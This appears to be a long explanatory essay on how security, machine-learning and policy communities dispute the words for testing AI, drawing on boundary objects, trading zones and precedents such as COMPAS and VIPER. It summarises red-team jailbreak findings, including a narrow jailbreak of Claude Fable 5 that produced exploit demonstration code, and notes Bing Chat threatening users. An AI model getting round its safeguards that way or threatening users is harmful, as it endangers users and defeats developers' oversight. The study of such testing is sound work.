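# How machine learning, security and policy communities came to share, and dispute, the words for testing AI

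## The communities that test AI and what each wants from a test

AI testing means finding out what an artificial intelligence system can do, where it fails and whether people can use it safely. Several professions do this work, and most of their words for it are older than the systems they test. Red teaming, which means testing a plan or system by acting as its adversary, came from the military and network security. "Audit" came from accounting and social science, "benchmark" from computer engineering, "safety case" from safety engineering, and "evaluation" from several fields. People from all these backgrounds now use the same words in the same meetings, contracts and laws, but often mean different things by them.

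Most of their disputes concern language models, programs that have learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. A chatbot such as ChatGPT is a language model that people use through conversation. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time. Because a model that can help with chemistry homework might also help someone make a poison, developers add safeguards. They train the model to refuse certain requests, and many also run classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. A jailbreak is a technique for getting past the safeguards. Developers usually release a model with a system card, a document that describes the tests they ran and the results.

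### One jailbreak, three readings

In the spring of 2026, a red team at Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, took about six hours to get OpenAI's newest chatbot to give hacking tips that its safeguards should have blocked. The New York Times (2026) reported in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* that the institute passes such findings to the companies, which try to fix the problem and report back.

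A security practitioner sees a vulnerability here. Since one person got in, others can too, and the practitioner wants to know how it was done and whether the repair holds. To a machine learning researcher, a single success is little evidence. The researcher wants to know how many attempts the team made, on which requests, and what share of them worked, because that gives a failure rate to compare with the previous model's and to lower in the next. A regulator weighs the six hours as evidence for or against allowing the product's release. All three understand the result, but they would respond differently to the claim that the model failed its test. The practitioner would agree, the researcher would find the claim premature, and the regulator would need a threshold for failure, which nobody has mentioned.

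Different communities can also read the same large number differently. The AI Security Institute writes on the page for its Frontier AI Trends Report that an exercise with the testing company Gray Swan "identified 62,000 vulnerabilities". Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* describes what appears to be the same exercise as 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, with more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. "Vulnerability" is a security word, and 62,000 vulnerabilities sounds like more than any company could repair. Dividing by the number of attempts gives a success rate of about 3.4 percent, which a researcher could track from year to year. That rate depends on who the attackers were and what they requested, so it doesn't estimate how often an ordinary user would get a harmful answer. Neither number settles whether any of the 22 models should be on the market.

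### Training, products and success

Security practitioners learn their trade by attacking and defending computer networks. They usually produce a vulnerability report, a private account of a weakness detailed enough for the owner to reproduce and repair it. Many firms pay outsiders for such reports through standing reward offers called bug bounties. One tester in the interview study *Organization Matters* (2025) described red teaming as "simulating adversarial hackers to discover the problems in networks or systems". For these practitioners, a test succeeds when the owner fixes a real weakness before an attacker finds it.

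Security testing seldom involves a score. Ciaran Martin, who founded and ran Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said on a Microsoft Research podcast that measures of what works in cybersecurity are "very, very hard to come by". On the same programme, Tori Westerhoff, a director of Microsoft's AI red team, compared the team to an indicator light that comes on when something is wrong, leaving other people to measure the problem fully and others to fix it.

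Machine learning researchers are trained to measure. They come from computer science and statistics, typically produce a paper with scores in it, and count it a success when other people can reproduce a score, use it to compare systems and then beat it. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* includes a result of this kind. The time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, a roughly 40-fold increase. A researcher can fairly call that progress, but a security practitioner may be more struck that the testers still got around the safety rules of every system they tried.

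Figures like these also depend on what testers ask the model for. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker reported needing about five hours to jailbreak one model on a narrow set of requests about biological misuse, and about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. Companies had invested much more in the first category than in the rest. A model can therefore look robust in its system card even though users post embarrassing jailbreaks on social media soon after its release.

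Regulators and the officials who work with them more often have a background in law or public administration, though governments have begun to hire scientists too. Regulators produce rules, licences and orders. They want their decisions to prevent harm and to stand up to challenge, which requires treating like cases alike. That is much easier with a clear threshold than with a list of weaknesses or a percentage.

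For AI, few such thresholds exist. The New York Times observed that governments have mostly not built review systems for AI like those they run for medicines or cars. The British institute can tell a company about a jailbreak, but it has no regulatory power. In the United States, President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that set up a framework for vetting the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) noted that participation was voluntary for developers and that officials had not yet finished the framework.

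### The Fable 5 dispute

Ten days after that order, the conflict between these readings became public. On June 9, 2026, the AI company Anthropic had released two versions of one underlying model: Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer, for a small number of trusted organisations doing defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found that requests worded a certain way led Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

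Officials considered the Amazon finding a serious hole and grounds for stopping the product. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* relays reports that they felt they had "proof". The law professor Alan Rozenshtein gives both sides' accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to repair the weakness or pull the model, that Anthropic had refused, and that the jailbreak gave users something like a working cyber weapon. Anthropic said that a tester had found a narrow jailbreak exposing a few minor flaws, which were already known and could also be found by other public models.

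Anthropic argued its case by comparison, much as a researcher would. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) distinguished narrow jailbreaks, which unlock some information in specific circumstances, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Testers inside and outside the company had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. The company argued that every safeguard in the industry has narrow jailbreaks, so recalling a model over one "would essentially halt all new model deployments". It later tested other models on the same task, and all of them, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit.

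Many security practitioners denied that there was a hole to close, although the profile above suggests they would have wanted it closed. Katie Moussouris, who coauthored the international standards for disclosing vulnerabilities and created the Pentagon's first bug bounty, read the Amazon paper at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the model had found a flaw, fixed it and tested the fix, which is what defenders need every day. "That is not a guardrail bypass," she concluded, and she argued that any attempt to remove the behaviour would weaken the model for defence. According to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*, more than a hundred security leaders and experts backed an open letter against the controls, which argued that reviewing code for flaws should not count as an offensive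 capability.

The public evidence favours the narrow reading, with some reservations. Anthropic ran the comparison with other models itself, and it chose Moussouris as a reviewer. She acknowledged that her fellow signatories had not yet read the paper when they signed the letter. O'Brien reported that the letter's organiser, the Stanford security expert Alex Stamos, later reviewed an analysis of the research and told reporters he found no risk that was absent from other public models. There is much less evidence for the other side, because the Commerce Department's letter, by Anthropic's account, gave no details of the concern.

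The settlement came on June 30. Anthropic (2026) explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* that it had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99 percent of cases, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The parties could treat the percentage as evidence of a repair, as a measured failure rate or as a reason to lift the controls, so they never had to agree on how serious the original finding was. Anthropic conceded that the industry has no consensus on how to describe the severity of a jailbreak, and that governments have no common standard for when to act.

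Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily someone could learn the technique. By Anthropic's own test results, the Amazon finding would score low on the first criterion, so the scale would favor Anthropic's side of the dispute that prompted it.

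### The older trades and the public

AI testers have also borrowed heavily from two professions that appear less often in these disputes, safety assurance and accounting audit. Safety assurance is the engineering field that builds and reviews arguments that an aircraft, a nuclear plant or a railway is acceptably safe. Its practitioners start from the whole system in its setting, ask what could go wrong, and require the operator to argue, with evidence, that the remaining risk is tolerable. A test result is one piece of that evidence, and the practitioners succeed when a sceptical reviewer accepts the argument. In accounting, an auditor examines a company's accounts against published rules and gives an opinion to shareholders and lenders, who cannot check the accounts themselves. That opinion is worth little unless the auditor is independent of the company's managers. Rishi Sunak, who created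 the British institute as prime minister, invoked the same principle when he told The New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework".

Social scientists at Data & Society, a research institute that studies how people build and use AI, ask whose interests public red-teaming exercises protect, and who gets to define what counts as problematic behaviour in a model. Every community profiled above assumes some answer to these questions. The Fable 5 dispute was about the second question, since the parties could not agree whether finding flaws in code was misbehaviour.

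### Why the groups came together after 2022

Before 2022 these communities overlapped little. Some security researchers studied attacks on machine learning systems, and some social scientists examined algorithms for bias, but most AI systems did one job, and the people who knew that job could test them. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, could leak private data, insult a customer, give bad medical advice or help somebody write malicious software, and no one profession had experience with all of these problems.

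Governments and companies responded by bringing the professions together. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest AI red-teaming exercise, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025). President Biden's Executive Order 14110 followed in October 2023, and the British government announced its institute that November. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) credits the order and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic with making red teaming a fixed part of AI evaluation, and adds that industry's efforts have often overshadowed academic work. The British institute's staff of roughly 100 now includes people from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies.

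The fields work side by side but have not merged. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) cites a systematic review which found that red teams for AI and red teams for computer networks operate mostly apart, each with its own researchers, resources and conferences. Some products, however, now belong to several communities at once. In July 2026 FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which ranks four frontier models by what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak them reliably. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attacks. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard for safeguards, so the same release contains a research score, a security finding and a draft rule.

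A shared vocabulary makes that kind of product possible, perhaps partly because its terms are loose. People who would never agree on a definition of red teaming can still agree to do some. Loose terms can also mislead, as CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explained after a December 2024 workshop with testers from government, industry and universities. When a company promises to red-team a model for safety, it is promising to try to measure how safe the model is, but many listeners hear a promise that the model will be safe afterwards. It is unclear whether loose definitions have done more to help these groups work together or to hide their disagreement about what a test proves. Decades earlier, sociologists studying a museum and a historian studying physics laboratories met the same problem, and the ideas they developed, the boundary object and the trading zone respectively,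 fit AI testing well.

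## Boundary objects and trading zones: cooperation without agreement

### The museum at Berkeley

Annie Alexander, heir to a Hawaiian shipping and sugar fortune, founded the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1908. She chose the zoologist Joseph Grinnell to direct it. Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, studied the museum's first three decades to find out how people who want different things from scientific work manage to do it together.

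Grinnell wanted to extend Darwin's theory. He thought changes in the environment drove natural selection, and to show this he needed decades of detailed records from the same places, showing which animals lived there. Alexander, who cared little for the theory, saw California's wildlife disappearing and wanted a careful record of it while it was still there. Many amateur naturalists wanted the same, and they enjoyed the expeditions. Trappers wanted money, and Alexander complained in a letter that she could hardly persuade one to kill an animal without hitting it on the head, which broke the skull. The university's administrators valued the museum for the funds and prestige it brought. When the president praised it in terms of dollars, Grinnell consoled Alexander by saying that the president and his colleagues "don't know any better".

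Star and Griesemer give two reasons why the museum succeeded anyway. One is that Grinnell standardised the methods. Collectors preserved each animal in a set way and recorded its habitat and time of capture in a standard notebook format. An amateur could learn these rules without knowing evolutionary theory, and a biologist could use the results years later. The rules covered how to collect but not why, so people who disagreed about evolution had no occasion to argue about it. Grinnell also had to keep the rules fairly simple, since collectors followed them while camping, setting traps and bargaining with farmers.

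The other reason is that the groups shared what Star and Griesemer call boundary objects, which are "weakly structured in common use, and become strongly structured in individual-site use". Several groups use the same object, but each gives it a more precise meaning in its own work.

California itself was a boundary object. Nearly everyone involved could agree to study and preserve wildlife within the state's borders. The amateurs' maps of California showed campsites, trails and good places to collect. The biologists' maps had the same outline but were shaded to show "life zones", an ecological concept that meant nothing to a person looking for a campsite. The outline alone had too little detail to guide anyone's work, but each group could work from its own detailed map without accepting the other's.

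Star and Griesemer found four types of boundary object at the museum, and said that there are surely more:

- A repository is an indexed collection, such as a library or the museum's own drawers of specimens, from which each group takes what it needs without explaining its purpose to the others.
- An ideal type is a description vague enough to fit no particular case exactly. The concept of a species is an example, since no single specimen matches it.
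- Coincident boundaries are a common outline with different contents, as with the maps of California.
- A standardised form collects the same information from scattered people and leaves out their local circumstances.

AI testing has candidates for each type of boundary object. A shared library of jailbreaks would be a repository. A frontier model that hackers, researchers and officials all examine for their own purposes has coincident boundaries. A system card is something like a standardised form, though each company designs its own. Words such as "red teaming" and "audit" are closest to ideal types, because no actual exercise matches the general idea. Such words can spread without a common procedure, whereas a repository needs an index and a form needs fields.

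The museum study famously concluded that "consensus is not necessary for cooperation nor for the successful conduct of work." The evidence comes mainly from the top of the organisation. University archives kept the papers of Grinnell, the director, and Alexander, the patron, while the amateurs' records were scattered, so Star and Griesemer admit that their account has a managerial bias. It shows that the arrangement suited Grinnell and Alexander, but provides much less evidence about whether it suited the trappers.

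### What later users left out

The concept became popular, but Star was unhappy with how people used it. Star (2010) restated its three components in *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !* ("This is not a boundary object"). The first, interpretive flexibility, means that different groups read the object differently. The second is how the groups organise their information and work around it. The third is the movement back and forth between the loose common version and the precise local ones. Star complained that most users of the concept had concentrated on interpretive flexibility and often confused it with this movement.

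The difference matters when applying the idea to AI. If an accountant, a sociologist and a programmer mean three different things by "audit", the word has interpretive flexibility, as almost any word does. The museum also had a chain of work. Entries in collectors' notebooks went into lists of the species found in an area. Biologists turned the lists into maps of ecological units and compared these with maps of rainfall and temperature to see what limited each animal's range. Grinnell's theory in turn determined what the notebooks had to record. To call "audit" a boundary object in Star's full sense, one would have to find a similar chain, in which people regularly turn the loose word into a definite procedure and bring the results back to a common stock.

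In a passage that Moore quotes from the English edition of her article, Star also wrote that over time people, "often administrators or regulatory agencies", tend to try to control the movement between loose and precise versions and to make the two equivalent. A law that defines red teaming does this. It may remove a confusion, but it may also remove the looseness that let different groups use the word at all. *The Boundaries of Boundary Objects* suggests that people find boundary objects hard to design on purpose because they attend to the object and neglect the processes that produce it. California became a boundary object in the course of the work at Berkeley, without anyone designing it as one.

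Critics have found limits to the concept of boundary objects. *Boundary Negotiating Artifacts* (2007) observes that the usual examples have either a standard structure, as forms, maps and grades do, or a natural one, as a bird does, and asks how groups without such structures begin to work together. This is a serious difficulty for AI testing, which adopted shared words well before it had shared methods. According to doc.surf's *Boundary object*, Isto Huvila studied archaeological reports and concluded that making a boundary object always expresses some group's dominance, so nobody should treat such objects as neutral or as proof of consent.

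### Trading without agreeing

The historian Peter Galison found a similar problem in physics. Theorists, experimenters and instrument makers each have their own journals, conferences and standards for deciding that something is real. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn had argued that scientists with different theories mean different things by words such as "mass", and cannot fully translate one another's claims. Yet theorists and experimenters worked together every day, which should often have been impossible if Kuhn was right.

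Galison's *Trading Zone* describes how physicists who disagreed about the meaning of "mass" accepted the same experiment as a test of their theories. In the early twentieth century, Max Abraham and Hendrik Lorentz held that an electron's mass came entirely from its own electromagnetic field. Albert Einstein had no such theory of matter and started from clocks and rulers. Yet when experimenters, including Kaufmann, measured the mass of fast electrons, all the theorists recognised that the results bore on their theories. Lorentz thought at one point that the results had refuted him and wrote that he was "at the end of my Latin". Einstein doubted that Kaufmann had done the work properly, but he never said that it measured the wrong thing. People who define a test's subject differently can therefore still accept its results as relevant, if they agree closely enough on what happens in the laboratory.

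A trading zone, in Galison's sense, is a place, partly physical and partly symbolic, where groups with different beliefs and methods agree on how to exchange work without agreeing on what it means. He takes the idea from anthropology. In the Cauca Valley of Colombia, peasants and landowners traded with the same pesos. Some peasants believed that a person could secretly have a banknote baptised in place of a child, and that the note, once spent, would return to its owner with other notes from the recipient's pocket. Landowners thought of money as something neutral that accumulates into capital. A peasant could still buy eggs in a landowner's shop, because the two only had to agree on the price.

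In a later essay, *Trading with the Enemy*, Galison (2010) described what the parties share as a "thin description". It includes just enough about an object for the exchange, whereas a thick description includes everything the object means to its owner. Two physicists with opposed theories can agree that a picture of particle tracks shows an electron hit by a neutrino. They may disagree about nearly everything else, including why the picture matters.

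Galison uses three terms from linguistics for the stages through which a language of exchange can grow. It may begin as a jargon, a few shared terms. A pidgin is a contact language with a reduced grammar and vocabulary, which people use for trade and similar purposes but nobody speaks from birth. A creole is a pidgin that has become rich enough to be a first language. In what is now Papua New Guinea, speakers of Motu used a simplified form of their language to trade pots and sea products for game. After the British took control, colonial police, many of them not native speakers, adopted and expanded the simplified form, and the people they arrested, some of high standing, took it back to their villages. Biochemistry went through the same stages, from a set of borrowings between biologists and chemists to a field in which students now train from the start. Galison does not think that such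 growth is inevitable. Some of the pidgins of the Korean War vanished when the fighting stopped, and so, more or less, did "neutronics", which nuclear scientists and health physicists hoped to turn into a field after 1945.

### Radar and the curve count

Radar is Galison's example of a trading zone that grew under pressure. The Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in late 1940 to build radar sets around a British source of microwaves, with physicists and electrical engineers at neighbouring desks. Ordinary circuit theory did not work for microwaves, because they are about as long as the components of a normal circuit and their energy radiates away from the wires. The physicist Julian Schwinger could describe how microwaves behaved in the hollow metal pipes that carried them, but his equations were too complicated for engineers who had to design equipment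 quickly.

The engineers had an old technique for such situations. They represented a loudspeaker, for example, as a simple electrical circuit that gave the same output for the same input, ignoring its real mechanics. Schwinger learned to construct these "equivalent circuits" for microwave pipes. He worked out the physics once and put the parts that did not affect the result into a few numbers, so the engineers could then calculate with ordinary algebra. Galison emphasises that this was more than translation, since neither group had the resulting rules before.

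After the war Schwinger took the habit back to theoretical physics. Calculations of how electrons interact with light had stalled because they involved processes at arbitrarily high energies that no one could work out. Schwinger separated the quantities that experimenters could measure and put the rest into a few parameters, a method that became part of what physicists call renormalisation. He later credited his radar work with leading him to it. The engineers' habit changed physics even though Paul Dirac, a leading theorist, resisted the idea until he died.

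The mathematicians and physicists who counted curves began with even less in common. Mathematicians had tried for about a century to count the curves of a given kind that fit on a certain surface. They had found 2,875 of the simplest kind and, by 1986, 609,250 of the next. Two Norwegian mathematicians then wrote a computer program for the third kind and got 2,682,549,425. Meanwhile, physicists working on string theory, which describes particles as tiny vibrating strings, had found a way to get such numbers from calculations about colliding strings, and their answer for the third kind was 317,206,375.

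Neither side understood how the other had reached its answer, but both knew that at least one of the two numbers was wrong. The Norwegians soon found an error in their program, corrected it and got the physicists' number. Galison calls that single number the smallest trading zone imaginable. Joint papers, conferences and graduate programmes followed, and within a few years the two groups were discussing whether to train students who could work in both fields.

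The clash was productive because each side had made a claim that the other could contradict. In AI testing, the two sides' claims often don't contradict each other. The count of 62,000 "vulnerabilities" is compatible with the success rate from the same exercise, so neither side has to find out what the other meant by a failure.

### When one side is stronger

"Trade" suggests a voluntary deal between equals, and critics have asked whether Galison's idea works when one party can give orders. He replies that influence still tends to run in both directions. At the Radiation Laboratory, the physicists had more prestige and controlled the programme, yet the engineers' way of calculating became central to the physicists' most abstract theory. Some linguists have found that the weaker group often supplies the grammar of a contact language and the stronger group the vocabulary. Galison suspects that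 radar was similar, with methods from the engineers and terms from the physicists, though he doubts that the pattern is universal. He also concedes that "trade" is no longer the right description if one side is so dominant that nothing from the other gets through.

This reply answers only part of the objection. It shows that weaker parties can affect the outcome, but not that they had any say in the terms or a fair share of the benefit. Harry Collins, Robert Evans and Michael Gorman addressed that gap by classifying trading zones according to whether the parties cooperate freely or under coercion, and whether their cultures end up merged or separate. In an inter-language zone, free cooperation ends in a merged culture with a new common language, as in biochemistry. In a fractionated zone, the parties cooperate freely but stay different. They rely on boundary objects, or on people with interactional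 expertise, who can talk fluently with a field's specialists but can't do their work. The other two types involve coercion. In a subversive zone, a dominant culture gradually replaces the other. In an enforced zone, the cultures stay separate, and the weaker side does as it is told and learns little of the stronger side's thinking, as galley slaves row without being taught to navigate.

A collaboration can move between these kinds of trading zone. The Fable 5 dispute began close to an enforced zone, with an order that Anthropic had to obey. It ended in something more like a trade, with a new classifier in exchange for an end to the controls.

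Galison's trading zones and Star and Griesemer's boundary objects overlap but differ. Galison treats a boundary object as a special case, a shared item that different groups collect and use without rules for combining it with other shared items. He compares it to a list of words at one moment, without the grammar. Both ideas have uses in AI. Scholars already describe safety cases as boundary objects, and a regulatory sandbox, in which companies try out products under an authority's supervision, has much in common with a trading zone.

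Galison warns against seeing trading zones everywhere. The idea applies only to fairly stable groups whose methods, values and standards fit together. AI testing seems to meet that condition at least partly, since AI red teaming and network red teaming still have separate researchers and conferences. But people who move between the two groups make them less distinct every year, and the idea of trade may soon not fit someone who trained in both.

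### The case for vague words

Neither theory says that people should be vague on purpose, but Eisenberg, a scholar of organisational communication, argued this in 1984. He called the practice strategic ambiguity, which Jarzabkowski, Sillince and Shaw (2010) define as ambiguity in how people communicate goals.

Eisenberg begins by observing that people in an organisation have several goals at once, and that these often conflict. A statement precise enough to rank the goals is likely to lose the support of people who would rank them differently. A vaguer one can win their agreement because, in Eisenberg's words as quoted in The Uncertainty Project's *What is the right amount of strategic ambiguity*, it can "foster agreement on abstractions without limiting specific interpretations". If the organisation needs its members to act together more than to think alike, vagueness may serve it better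 than clarity. Eisenberg concludes that clarity is the wrong standard for judging whether communication works.

He names three benefits of ambiguity. It allows "unified diversity", in which people work together while they continue to differ. It makes change easier, since an organisation can reinterpret a loose goal without abandoning it. It also "amplifies existing source attributions and preserves privileged positions". Listeners fill in a vague message with what they already think of the speaker, so a speaker they trust gets the benefit of the doubt.

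The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that everyone stays free to interpret the message in their own way. Institute for PR's *Ambiguous Communication* summarises research in which employees received vague messages from management. The employees understood the messages as their managers told them to, rather than forming a variety of interpretations. They were aware of the problems but persuaded themselves that this was natural.

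The value of acting together also depends on the task. In *Ambiguity in Organization Theory*, Cappellaro, Compagni and Vaara (2023) find evidence that ambiguity can mobilise people for a common cause but can also create major problems. They describe research that traces accidents and disasters to people interpreting the same situation differently. A well-known example is Karl Weick's study of the Mann Gulch fire, in which a crew of firefighters lost any shared understanding of what was happening. A company that wants its departments to support a broad strategy can tolerate different interpretations much better than a fire crew can, and a test of a dangerous system may resemble either case.

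Eisenberg's third benefit helps the speaker but can mislead the listener. CSET described listeners mistaking a promise to red-team for a promise of safety. A company that people already trust gains most from this misunderstanding, and it can later say, correctly, that it promised only to test. Public bodies have similar reasons to be vague. *Strategic ambiguity in communicating public sector change*, a study of New Zealand's main science-funding agency, argues that communication staff may use ambiguity to manage stakeholders' competing demands and to encourage a variety of responses from them. Ambiguity is harder to defend when stakeholders need to know what a regulator will prohibit.

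### The case against

In *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (September 2026), Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone named the harmful kind of shared word a "counterfeit boundary object", meaning a term whose users each wrongly believe that the others read it as they do. They argue that groups sharing a genuine boundary object can negotiate because they know their readings differ, while users of a counterfeit one cannot because they are unaware of the difference.

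Their argument concerns psychological words for AI systems, such as "learning" and "trust". A word gets its meaning from the practices of the field that uses it. To a developmental psychologist, "learning" implies a continuing person whom experience changes. Officials and managers who borrow the word take on some of that implication without noticing, because "learning" sounds like a plain description. They may then assume that a deployed AI agent is learning from its conversations when its internal settings are fixed. They design oversight for the system they imagine, and the oversight fails. A manager might, for example, treat a system's good record as evidence of character and give it more freedom in conditions that nobody has tested.

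The evidence for the last step is thin. The paper's opening example is Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that in February 2023 professed love for a journalist and threatened users. Microsoft said that long conversations could leave the model "confused", and limited the length of conversations. Lasser-Chere and colleagues suggest that this language made it harder for the company to see more technical remedies. They present their work as a conceptual analysis, and acknowledge that they cannot show that other words would have led to other decisions and that a limit on length is defensible on purely technical grounds.

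A second difficulty is that the paper distinguishes counterfeits from trading zones by origin. In a trading zone each community develops its own meaning for a word, whereas a counterfeit comes from another field and brings that field's assumptions with it. By that standard nearly every word in AI testing is suspect, because testers borrowed nearly all of them. Yet physicists benefited from equivalent circuits, which also came from another field and brought an engineer's assumptions with them. The borrowing was safe because Schwinger knew that the circuit on paper was a stand-in for the metal pipe. It therefore makes more sense to judge a word by what its present users believe about one another than by where it came from.

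The museum does not fit the definition of a genuine boundary object very well either. Grinnell knew that the university's president valued the museum in dollars, but nothing in the account suggests that the president understood Grinnell's theory of evolution or knew how much of the museum's work depended on it. Such ignorance did little harm, because the president never had to make a decision that relied on the theory. Wrong beliefs about what other people mean are probably common in any large enterprise, but they become dangerous when somebody acts on them.

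### Two meanings of "fair"

A dispute of this kind has already arisen in computing, over COMPAS, a program that American courts used to score defendants on their risk of reoffending. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants in one Florida county who had not reoffended within two years, COMPAS had rated 45 percent of black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants as medium or high risk. ProPublica called the program biased, but Northpointe, the company that sold it, replied that it was fair because defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend whether they were black or white.

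Both could be right about the numbers. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed why with a short formula. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends. Let *V* be the share of people with a high score who do reoffend, which was roughly Northpointe's measure, and let *T* be the share of reoffenders whom the program catches. The false alarm rate *F*, ProPublica's measure, is the share of people who do not reoffend but get a high score anyway. These four quantities are tied together:

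*F* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *V*)/*V* × *T*

Suppose that *V* and *T* are both 60 percent in two groups of 1,000 people. If half of the first group reoffends, the program correctly flags 300 of the 500 reoffenders. Since those 300 must make up 60 percent of everyone it flags, it also flags 200 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, a false alarm rate of 40 percent. If 30 percent of the second group reoffends, there are 120 false alarms among 700 people, a rate of about 17 percent. No program can equalise *V*, *T* and the false alarm rate across the two groups unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the program makes no mistakes.

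Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues (2019), in *This Thing Called Fairness*, used the COMPAS dispute to show how one word can hide several concepts. Lawyers tend to connect fairness with discrimination and proper procedure, while social scientists tend to connect it with power and institutions. Philosophers ask what is morally right, and people in quantitative fields look for a property they can write as an equation. The paper offers a structured way for these groups to say which concept they mean, so that they can identify their real disagreements and work together on the rest.

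At first, "fair" looked like a counterfeit boundary object, since ProPublica and Northpointe each thought the other had the wrong answer to the same question. The formula showed that they were asking different questions. It didn't settle which measure a court should prefer, but people could now argue about that openly. The case also gives Eisenberg's side some support, because the loose word brought lawyers, statisticians and sociologists to the same conferences, and many of them might have stayed away from a meeting about false alarm rates. Defendants benefited much less from the ambiguity, since courts kept using the scores while the experts worked out what they were arguing about.

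### A chip with a proof

The second precedent concerns "proof", a word that sounds far more exact. In the 1980s a research establishment of Britain's Ministry of Defence designed VIPER, a microprocessor for systems in which a fault could kill people. The chip was publicized as having a mathematical proof that its design matched its specification. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who followed the case in *The Fangs of the VIPER* (1991) and later work, found that people meant quite different things by the word.

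The designers had described the chip at several levels, from a statement of what it should do down to its circuits. To prove the design correct in the strictest sense, they had to link each level to the next by formal logic. Avra Cohn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, used a theorem-proving program to establish the first link and part of the second. For the lower levels, the designers relied largely on simulation and less formal reasoning. Cohn wrote that a proof can show that one description of a chip agrees with another, but not that a description matches the physical chip or what its designer intended. Reviewers working for NASA later concluded that the whole effort fell short of formal verification.

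Charter Technologies, a company that had licensed VIPER technology, sued the ministry in January 1991, arguing that the claim of proof was a misrepresentation that had cost it money. Charter went into liquidation before the case came to court, so no judge ruled on what counts as a proof. Logicians held that "proof" should mean a complete formal derivation. Martyn Thomas, who ran a British software company, objected that most of mathematics would fail that test, since mathematicians normally persuade one another with arguments that leave out many steps. He thought engineers were entitled to use the word too.

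Within the project, Cohn could pass her results to the designers, who could use them alongside their simulations without sharing her standard of proof, much as physicists and engineers had worked together on radar. Trouble arose when "proof" reached Charter, a customer that could not inspect the work and had to rely on the word. Charter could complain that it had not received what it paid for without showing that a single chip had malfunctioned. This case is harder for Eisenberg than fairness is, because the vague word was part of the product.

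The ministry's own solution was to use two terms. Its 1991 interim standard for safety-critical software distinguished "formal proof", a complete sequence of logical steps, from "rigorous argument", the sort of reasoning that mathematicians publish. Engineers could no longer present one as the other. Star's warning about officials who fix the meaning of loose words seems less worrying here, because the standard allowed both practices and let buyers tell them apart.

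### What to ask about a shared word

These cases suggest three questions for the vocabulary of AI testing.

To find out whether each side knows that the other reads a word differently, researchers can use interviews, contracts that spell out the term, or the surprise of people who discover the difference late. Two dictionary definitions show only that the readings differ. One side may also know when the other doesn't. Cohn knew the limits of her proof, but Charter said it did not. A term that looks like an honest boundary object to the people who produce a test may be a counterfeit to those who receive the result.

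Communities can work together without agreeing when each can judge what it receives by its own standards. A biologist could check a specimen's label, and a radar engineer could see whether the set worked. Similarly, a company can try a reproducible jailbreak that a hacker hands it, whether or not the two agree to call it a vulnerability. Agreement becomes necessary when one party has to act on the other's interpretation and cannot check it, as when a court accepts a score as fair or an official approves a model because somebody has "evaluated" it.

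**Who is harmed when groups understand a word differently?** Groups that trade regularly can often repair a misunderstanding themselves, as the mathematicians did when they found the error in their program. But the harm may instead fall on someone outside the exchange who had no part in choosing the word. The defendants in Florida were in that position, and so are most people who use a chatbot. They will probably never read its system card, but they may rely on a headline about the model passing its tests.

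## Red teaming: from war games to prompting chatbots

A red team was originally the enemy in a war game. In the early nineteenth century the Prussian army adopted a tabletop game with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy, as *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* recounts. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union and a blue team played the United States. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) attributes the colour to the Soviet enemy, but the Prussian game used red for the enemy more than a century before the Cold War.

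A military red team attacks its own side's plan by looking for ways an intelligent opponent could defeat it. Commanders can respond to each finding by changing the plan or accepting the risk. They have little use for a failure rate, since an army carries out most plans only once.

Intelligence failures broadened red teaming to include questioning one's own side's thinking. Before the Yom Kippur War of 1973, Israeli analysts unanimously judged that Arab troop movements were no threat. After the war, Israeli intelligence set up a unit to argue against whatever view prevailed. In response to the failures of September 11 and Iraq, the US Army opened a school at Fort Leavenworth that taught officers to challenge assumptions. The school's handbook has been titled both *The Red Team Handbook* and *The Applied Critical Thinking Handbook*.

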